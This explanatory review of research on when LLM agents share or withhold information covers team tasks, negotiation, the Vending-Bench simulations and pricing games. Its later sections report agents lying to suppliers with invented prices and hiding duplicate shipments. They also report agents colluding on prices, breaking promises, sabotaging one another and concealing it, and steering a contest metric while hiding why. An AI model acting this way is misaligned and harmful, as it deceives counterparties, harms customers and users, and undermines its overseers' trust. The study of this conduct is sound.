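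This is the best evidence that any of the models were unwilling to share, and it mostly concerns o3. o3-mini's notes support the overload explanation. Only 0.1 percent of them contained such phrases, even though o3-mini completed fewer tasks than o3, at 27 per run, in the runs the notes came from.

Some of o3's apparent unwillingness to share may also have come from misunderstanding the rules. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send, but one agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". The prompt described sending as a way to "transfer" information, which may have encouraged the mistake. Each fact also came with a number labelled as its value. This number was the content of the fact, such as a sales figure, but it is easy to misread as how much the fact is worth, and the fact o3 used as a bargaining chip had a value of 100. An agent that believes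 it loses whatever it sends has a reason to hold on to facts even if it cares only about the group.

The prompt also showed each agent a board of every agent's revenue, with its own marked, which could suggest a competition despite the instruction to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may write reasons that justify their choices but did not determine them.

### Three ways to get more sharing

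Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first added explicit instructions to request all the facts needed, send facts to agents who ask, and hand in tasks as soon as possible. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the revenue from a task, for each fact it shared truthfully. The third hid the revenue board, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

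| Model | Baseline | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sending | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

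The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which Yadav and colleagues take as a sign that o3 had been failing to cooperate. That is plausible, since the bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to send facts. But if the bonus counts as revenue, it gives the same reason to an agent that cares only about the group. It also makes it obvious that sending facts is part of the job.

Explicit instructions raised o3's output by 83 percent without changing anyone's payoff. That is easier to explain if o3 hadn't worked out what cooperating involved than if it was determined to withhold. The share of complete tasks that o3 handed in rose from 45 to 73 percent, while the share of requests it answered fell slightly, from 60 to 57 percent. GPT-5-mini also gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, although the automated runs had suggested that it was able to cooperate but unwilling.

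The share of requests answered is a poor measure of withholding. Under the explicit instructions, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 57 percent of requests, yet its teams completed 166 tasks. Many unanswered requests do no harm, because an agent that asks several teammates who have the same fact needs a reply from only one of them.

Hiding information helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes. It may have helped by removing the comparison with other agents' revenue, or just by giving the model less to read. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with less information, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

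The evidence suggests that o3 was partly unwilling to share, possibly because it misunderstood the rules, and that o3-mini was mostly unable to keep up. Unlike the prey that learned to hide its position from predators, neither model had anything to gain from withholding information.

### Who volunteers information when nobody asks?

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a place where they could all read and write, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without being told to. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) recount this incident in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* and test 13 newer models to see which communicate without instructions.

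Each run used five copies of one model. Each copy had eight hidden functions, formulas that turn six input numbers into one output. It could test each function at eight points and then had to write code that predicted the output at new points. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always guessing the average scored about 0.5. Each copy's stated objective was its own average score.

In some runs, the prompt also mentioned that a shared message board was available, but didn't mention other agents. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions but didn't know they were the same. By pooling their tests, they could have had up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight. The table shows averages over ten runs, and the last column compares runs with and without the board.

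| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Gain from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.60 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
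| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.01 |

Nine models posted messages to the board, but only three gained much from it. Timing seems to explain much of the difference. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, Astra's agents started sharing results only after using seven of their eight tests on each function. Argon's agents, given the same functions, asked one another to wait to test until they had a joint plan, and then tested different points. Fable's agents typically found an empty board, worked alone, and posted a summary when they finished. With 16 or more tests per function, none of their teammates read these summaries. An agent can therefore report all its results without informing anyone, which is positive signalling without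 positive listening.

### When teammates have the same problem

For five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many functions the agents had in common and how many tests each agent could run. Luna never posted. The other four posted more on average when the agents had functions in common, but the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some test limits, for Sol.

Sol's behaviour with 16 tests per function suggests how this works. Before reading anything from a teammate, the five agents posted about 3.5 messages per run in total, whether or not they had functions in common. After they started reading, they posted 7.7 more if they had no functions in common and 31.8 more if they had all eight in common. In one run with no functions in common, a Sol agent compared its values with a teammate's, reported that they didn't match, and posted nothing further. Its results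 were of no use to the teammate, so this silence isn't withholding.

Agents also needed enough information to offer their teammates. Sol and Astra posted most when they had eight or 16 tests per function. With four, they often asked for general advice and rarely discovered that they were working on the same functions. With 32, some judged they could manage alone.

### Why silence on the board doesn't prove withholding

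Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Luna withheld information in the sense that they had results the other agents could have used and a board to post them on, but didn't post them. Nobody had told them that other agents existed or that those agents had the same functions. An agent that doesn't know it has teammates has no reason to share its results, so this lack of awareness is enough to explain why they didn't post.

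In a further experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues gave agents a clearer reason to respond. They removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked for data. Sol and Astra replied in every run with four or eight tests per function. Of the 150 Luna agents, 149 found the note, and none replied. Fable rarely replied. Some of its agents described the request as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, which is reasonable caution towards an unexplained note. Other agents were unwilling to share because they thought it wouldn't improve their own score, which was consistent with their objective. One Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so.

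Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more in this study, whereas Yadav and colleagues found no link between ability and cooperation. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different models and measured different behaviour. Agents in the company task had a group goal and kept receiving requests, but answering a request didn't raise the answering agent's revenue. Agents working on the hidden functions had individual goals and received no requests at first, but they could get useful data back if they posted their own. A capable and entirely selfish agent would post its data in the hidden-function task and be indifferent to answering requests in the company task.

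Answering requests and volunteering information may also be separate habits. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 88 percent of requests in the company task, while Sonnet 5.5 posted nothing on the board. OpenAI's larger models showed the opposite pattern. o3 was near the bottom of the first table, while Sol and Astra were among the most active on the board. These models come from different generations, so the comparison is only suggestive. Eichhorn and colleagues also note that their agents had no reason to withhold information or mislead, so the results don't show how they would behave towards a rival.

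### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Even agents that know they are in a discussion can fail to recognise which of their facts matter. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group has to make a decision. The facts that all members share favour the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts is known to only one member. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models.

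In one scenario, four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

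None of the four private facts looks decisive alone. For example, the high river doesn't seem to be an obstacle unless you also know about the dam. The agents also don't know that their information differs, so each may assume that the others have already considered its fact. They share the goal of finding the right answer, and none would gain by withholding a fact, so this is a clear case of agents being unaware that their teammates need their information.

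Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. On three of these tasks, 13 percent of people were right before discussion and 39 percent afterwards, compared with 60 percent of those who had every fact from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 1 to 23 percent, compared with 73 percent when they had every fact. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

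Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test with more recent models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents picked the better option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, while groups of the other Claude models did so in 17 to 36 percent. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. The groups of other Claude models did worse than the 50 percent expected by chance because the facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option.

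A wrong vote is not enough to tell whether the agent with the deciding fact kept quiet or the others ignored it. Li and colleagues found that their agents could use the private facts once one of them had mentioned them, which suggests that the agents in the models they tested were keeping quiet. The strong result for Mythos 5 suggests that the problem is not permanent, though even its groups did worse than a single agent that had all the facts.

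Estimates of how often agents fail to share information depend heavily on the task and the labels used for failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 labels, and poor information sharing was among the rarest. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), where several tasks split the facts between agents, the rate of "information withholding" was 18.5 percent before training and 18.7 percent after, even though the trained agents shared more of their private facts.

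### When the message arrives but doesn't help

In other experiments, agents communicated a lot and still failed at most tasks. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from real software projects. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the code, and the two features often affected the same lines. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

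The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of conflicting edits but had no significant effect on success. The pairs often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

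| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist | 42% |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made promises its partner couldn't check | 32% |
| The agents didn't pass on information or answer questions | 26% |

Only the last cause could involve withholding, so withholding can explain at most about a quarter of these failures. In the most common case, the partner received the information but didn't use it.

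Later systems have done better. *Relic* (2026) compares its results with those of earlier systems on most of the same benchmark, where the best earlier pair of equal partners succeeded on 59 percent of tasks. In a smaller comparison of 47 tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6, one agent working alone succeeded on 26, two ordinary partners on 13, and two partners with additional organisation on 28. Using a newer model therefore didn't remove the difficulty by itself, but changing how the pair worked together could.

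Agents can also avoid the problem by working separately. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, using a forum and a shared store of code. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but the teams accepted few of them because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 often worked on the same files as others and still got most of its changes accepted. An agent that keeps to its own files isn't necessarily withholding anything, since teammates need to know less when the work is divided this way.

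### Sharing half a map

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used a simpler task to separate teamwork from ability. Two agents each get a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, but together the maps show every square. The agents must agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent gets both incomplete maps. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone.

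Many pairs shared their information but still failed, because they didn't establish what their messages meant. In one exchange, a Grok-3 agent gave positions as row and column, while its partner used column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first.

The order of speaking also mattered. Davidson and colleagues scored each pair by how much of the route it completed, with 1 for reaching the goal. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In a typical opening, o3 explained its coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the information it lacked. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a vaguer message, o3 tended to copy its style and discuss only the next few squares.

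Although o3 did poorly in the company task, it readily offered information in the maze, where neither agent could succeed alone, so it was not generally reluctant to share. How much it shared depended on the situation, and even on how its partner happened to begin.

### When the message is too small

Teammates may also lose information because their messages have room only for a conclusion. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a case that we can retell with coin tosses. Alice sees the first and third tosses, and Bob sees the second. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

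0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose Alice and Bob may each say only which answer currently looks better. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her, and she says "yes" if the first toss was heads. Bob can now work out the second term as well. But 0.15 is smaller than 0.20, so that term never changes which answer looks better, and he repeats what Alice said. She learns nothing from this and gives the same answer again.

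If the tosses are heads, tails and heads, both say "yes", although the probability of "yes" is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45. The pair settles on the less likely answer whenever the second toss is tails and the third is heads, which is a quarter of the time. If Bob states his probability instead, he says 0.55 when the second toss is tails and 0.85 when it is heads, so Alice can work out that toss and correct the answer.

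Bob shares as much as his message format allows. Like the scout whose lamp has too few colours, he has to send the same message in different situations, which hurts both partners. A richer format doesn't necessarily help language models, however. When Shi and colleagues asked models in the maze task to state probabilities, the results were often no better than when the models named only a move, because the stated probabilities were unreliable.

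The most capable recent agents are better at working within such limits. In the card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and can share what they see only through a limited supply of hints. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents playing with copies of themselves averaged up to 21.93 points out of 25 in the two-player game, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier system based on language models. Weaker models scored lower. Hanabi players all receive the same score and know that their partners can't see their own cards, so a high score shows that an agent can share information under tight limits, but not that it would recognise the need to share without being told.

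## What do language model agents disclose to competitors and counterparties?

Teammates benefit from sharing what they know, but many agents deal with agents that work for someone else. When one language model buys a bicycle from another, each acts for a user who wants a good price and would serve that user badly by telling the other everything. Whether an agent should withhold a fact depends on who is entitled to it.

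### Keeping a price limit secret

A buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer would pay. Suppose a seller values a bicycle at $40 and thinks the buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the seller names a single final price p, its average gain is (p − 40)(100 − p)/100, which is highest at $70. A buyer willing to pay $100 therefore gets the bicycle for $70 if its agent keeps the limit secret, but the seller can ask for nearly $100 if the agent reveals it.

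Most users would want their agent to keep their price limit private here, and the seller has no right to know it. But a seller who doesn't know the limit may ask for $70, which a buyer with a limit of $60 will refuse, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both sides better off. In this example, half of the deals worth making fail for that reason.

Silence is different when a supplier delivers the same crate twice by mistake and the buyer's agent doesn't mention it. The supplier has a right to the extra crate or to payment for it, so the silence harms someone with a claim to the information.

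Agents sometimes reveal their users' spending limits to the other side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled over the employees' real belongings with no human involved. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent advertised for a bicycle and announced that it had up to $100 for the right one. Another offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its user had allowed it to buy something for under $5. The first disclosure may have done little damage, since every participant had $100 to spend and the seller of a folding bicycle asked for only about $75, which the agents negotiated down to $65.

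In two of the four versions of the market, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic didn't measure what the agents disclosed, so Haiku may have got worse prices because it revealed its users' price limits or because it bargained badly. Users rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a user whose agent reveals their limit probably won't learn of it from the result.

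### Language models in the scout's place

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the scout's job in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model received the position, the bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one message. The table pools seven models and leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. Both scores are the mutual information between position and message as a share of the maximum, so 1 is full honesty and 0 is babbling.

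| Bias | Intervals in the finest equilibrium code | Score of that code | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but always far more than the equilibrium code does. They typically reported the position plus their own bias, and didn't group positions into intervals. With food at 400 metres and a bias of 80 metres, the message was 480. That message is false, but a partner who knows the habit can subtract 80 and recover the exact position.

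The receiver in this benchmark did know the scout's habit, because it was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to the messages. Vagueness can't help a scout against such a receiver. At a bias b of 0.12, a scout that reveals everything loses b², or 0.0144, on average, while a scout that uses the two-interval code loses 0.0496. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness helps. The benchmark also leaves out trusting receivers, which would take "480" literally and stop exactly where the scout wanted.

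Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference, but some could produce the equilibrium code when the prompt gave the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the prompt gave a number too large for any equilibrium, Gemini still named the true intervals in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, so it may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number it received.

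The first analysis of these messages wrongly classed GPT-5.5 as a vague sender at a bias of 0.01, with a score of 0.17, although 80 percent of its messages named one of the seven correct intervals exactly. The program read only the first number in each message, so it placed the 7 in "Interval 7" on the same scale as a position of 0.51. Correcting this error raised the score to 0.54. Anyone who measures withholding with an automated reader should also check the raw messages, because the program can misread a clear message and score it as vague.

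Nobody had trained these models in the game, whereas the lookup-table pairs of Condorelli and Furlan learned to be vague through trial and error. The language model studies that do include training are about persuasion. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small persuaders by reinforcement learning. A study by He and colleagues used imitation instead. After a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had learned from about 1,700 successful exchanges by DeepSeek-V3.1, its acceptance rate with explicit calculations rose from 51 to 95 percent. Both studies measure how well the persuader persuades, not how much it withholds.

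### Invented quotes and hidden shipments

Models in a simulated market made false statements to suppliers and also withheld information from them. In Vending-Bench, run by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with the highest balance it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs by each of the three models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

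All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

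Opus could have kept its real prices private, as any buyer may. Instead, much like the models in the scout's role, it shifted a true number by a steady amount in its own favour. A supplier that knew this habit could have divided by 0.79 to recover the real prices, but this supplier didn't know it, so the exaggeration could work.

Other cases were plain omissions. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had never charged it for. Grok's silence about the duplicates withheld information that the supplier had a claim to know, even if the user might well profit from that silence.

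Success in the game didn't require lying. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average balance, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

### When rivals tell each other too much

Customers can lose when agents share information freely. In a Bertrand pricing game, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit, charge 14, and split 100 customers equally, so that each earns 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes all the customers and earns 399. Prices tend to fall towards 10 as long as each seller worries that the others will undercut it.

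Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

The sellers withheld very little from one another. They shared their costs and pricing plans, which rivals must keep from each other if they are to compete, and the customers who would pay the agreed prices were not part of the conversation. A bonus for sharing facts helped several of the teams in the previous section, but here it would have made these agreements easier to reach.

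Agents in Anthropic's pricing game still didn't compete after every direct channel between them was removed. They read a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. They may have been signalling through prices, but agents that reason alike may also arrive at the same price with little signalling. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on one model independently gave their piece of work the same name. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the pricing game, so the result shows that collusion happens readily, but not how often.

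In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its rivals to propose charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the business publication Inc., and Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3. But Inc. also relays Andon Labs' finding that the model kept its cheap suppliers secret and steered rivals towards more expensive ones.

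These are three different kinds of conduct. A business owner would want an agent to keep a good supplier secret, and competitors have no right to the name. Steering competitors to bad suppliers is deception. Agreeing on prices is disclosure, and it harms customers. Opus 4.6 shared information that raised its profit and hid information that would have lowered it, much as the evolved robots stopped lighting up near food. But its secrecy came from a goal in a prompt rather than from selection in the game. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a blog post about the test, quotes the instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the final balance. The post also reports that the model referred to "in-game time", so the model may have behaved this way because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The evidence on hidden suppliers is thin, consisting of a few episodes involving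 one model with no reported rate.

An agent's promise about future prices doesn't bind it. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. Sol then broke its own promise by charging $2.14. Its rivals lost sales because they had relied on that promise, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi.

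Some models collude much more readily than others. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. Yet all three newer models deceived suppliers, so an agent that refuses to fix prices isn't necessarily candid with the firms it trades with.

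### Agents with contradictory instructions

Two agents may also conflict because neither knows what the other's user asked for. Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work and concealed their actions, sometimes by passing off their own programs as harmless or as another agent's. The instruction each agent had received would have explained the conflict, and a user would usually have no reason to keep that instruction secret.

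In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents left one another written explanations, apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of its runs one agent first won by force and then reversed this. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all.

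Disclosure probably helped, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of a general willingness to stop fighting. Showing each agent the others' instructions at the start would separate the two. If the older models still fought, missing information would not be the main cause of the fighting.

Some truces also rested on incomplete disclosure. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the software would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Like the prosecutor in the model of Bayesian persuasion, it could help choose the test and so didn't need to falsify any results. But the prosecutor's judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how the investigation works, while this agent tried to hide why it preferred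 certain measurements. The losing agents accepted the outcome and gave up on what their own users had asked for.

### Listening to four scouts

How much an agent gains from misleading others depends on whether they check what it tells them. In another experiment, Anthropic had a Claude model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, and their reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable.

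Suppose three scouts report on the same road. Two give its speed as 60, and the third lies and gives 20. A listener that averages the reports gets about 47 and wrongly prefers another road with a speed of 50. A listener that has already caught this scout contradicting two others can ignore its report and choose correctly. Anthropic compared the models with both strategies, trusting everyone and learning who lies.

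As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the strategy of learning who lies. The scouts were scripted, so these results concern only the listener. But they suggest that a lie will work better against some models than others, as the invented soda price worked against a supplier that didn't check it.

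An agent's honesty doesn't protect it from dishonest counterparties. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models but sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

Comparing sources exposes lies more easily than omissions. If only one scout can see that a bridge is closed and it doesn't mention this, its silence contradicts none of the other reports. The listener has reason to suspect an omission only if it knows what that scout could see, just as the partner of the scout with the unreliable camera had to know how often there was a photo to send.

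## How can a multi-agent system be built so that the right information is shared?

A listener can rarely expose an omission, but the system's designer can make omissions less likely by choosing how each agent is rewarded, what form its messages take and which other agents it can reach. Changing the rewards can lead an unwilling agent to share. A better message format helps an agent that doesn't know what its partner needs or can't communicate it. If the agents have different owners, though, no single designer controls all the rewards, and some of the information should stay private.

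### Paying the team instead of the agent

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a task that no agent could do alone. Each agent got a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. The agents had no roles or turn order, and could send messages or read their inbox at any time.

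Every member of a team received the same reward, which was zero if the team failed and between 0.75 and 1 if it succeeded. Successful teams received more if they had written less text. After training, these teams solved 93 percent of new problems, compared with 35 percent for teams trained only to imitate successful examples and 13 percent for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself.

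As training went on, the agents with individual rewards increasingly checked what their teammates had sent before announcing anything themselves, and in the end many announced nothing. An agent's number helps only its teammates, so each agent did better by waiting for the others, and when all of them waited, nobody could complete the list. With the shared reward, every agent in about 80 percent of teams ended up announcing its number exactly once. The two conditions differed only in the reward, so this is good evidence that language models can learn from individual rewards to withhold information from teammates, although Jha and colleagues did only one training run per condition.

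In a second task, where agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent could reach the exit alone, so reports from teammates helped it earn its own reward. That explains why agents would read messages, but not why they would keep sending them. Unlike the agents in the first task, these agents had started from demonstrations that included messages, so they may have kept sending them out of habit.

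A shared reward also can't guarantee that every message gets through. Suppose an agent receives and correctly records each teammate's number 95 percent of the time. It would have the full list 86 percent of the time in a team of four (0.95³), but only 46 percent of the time in a team of 16 (0.95¹⁵). The trained teams kept their advantage over the alternatives with up to 12 agents, but every method struggled with 16.

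### Paying for useful facts

A team reward comes only after the task ends, and it credits every message a successful team sent, including the useless ones. CoSIR, the method introduced in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, scores individual messages instead. This requires a training task simple enough that the value of each fact can be calculated. In that task, two to four agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes. The option with the highest total is best, but each agent sees only some of the ratings.

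A program works out how likely the best option looks to each agent, given the ratings that agent has seen or heard. It then calculates the team's surprisal,

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(best option | what the agent knows),

where the sum runs over the agents. A message earns the amount by which it lowers Φ. If it raises the probability of the best option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone has is worth nothing. Agents also earn rewards for asking for a rating that would help, and for choosing and adding up correctly with the ratings they have.

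The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks. The table shows each model's average score out of 100 and its score when trained only on the team's final result.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the final result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The gains are modest, but they carried over to tasks very unlike a table of ratings. On Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 64 to 75 percent, and the share of private facts its agents disclosed rose from 68.5 to 74.3 percent. More disclosure is probably only part of the explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B's agents disclosed just 24.5 percent of their private facts, yet they chose correctly about as often as Qwen3-8B's. Across the three models, the rate of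 "information withholding" did not improve, while the rate of ignoring a teammate's input fell from 26.3 to 22.8 percent, so the agents may have improved as much at using what teammates told them as at sharing.

### What paying for messages can distort

A flat reward per message encourages agents to send unnecessary messages. The sharing bonus used by Yadav and colleagues rewards each accurate fact, including facts that nobody needs. Rewarding usefulness avoids this, but an agent could then earn the reward by inventing a rating that happens to favour the best option. CoSIR therefore rewards only useful statements that are true and that the speaker had grounds for, and it penalises fabrications.

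True statements can also make the team temporarily worse off. For example, the best option may have one poor rating, and a listener who hears that rating first will think less of the option. If agents lost reward for reporting the rating, they would learn to hide unfavorable information about good options, so CoSIR doesn't penalize them for it.

That protection lets agents get a larger reward by sharing bad news first, unless some further adjustment prevents it. Suppose a listener gives the best option a probability of 1/2. A poor rating lowers this to 1/4, and a good one then brings it back to 1/2. The listener is no closer to the answer, but a rule that ignores the fall still awards 1 bit for the rise. This does little harm if the agents eventually share everything, but it could matter if the discussion stops early.

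CoSIR can check all this because the program has access to the whole table. In most real tasks nobody can calculate how useful a fact is, so a designer would have to rely on estimates, and agents might learn to get high estimates without sharing the most useful information.

Rewarding agents for their individual contributions can even cause them to withhold information. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) warns that agents rewarded for how much they seem to have contributed may claim false credit, or obscure their work so that teammates can't take credit for it. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it follows from the incentive.

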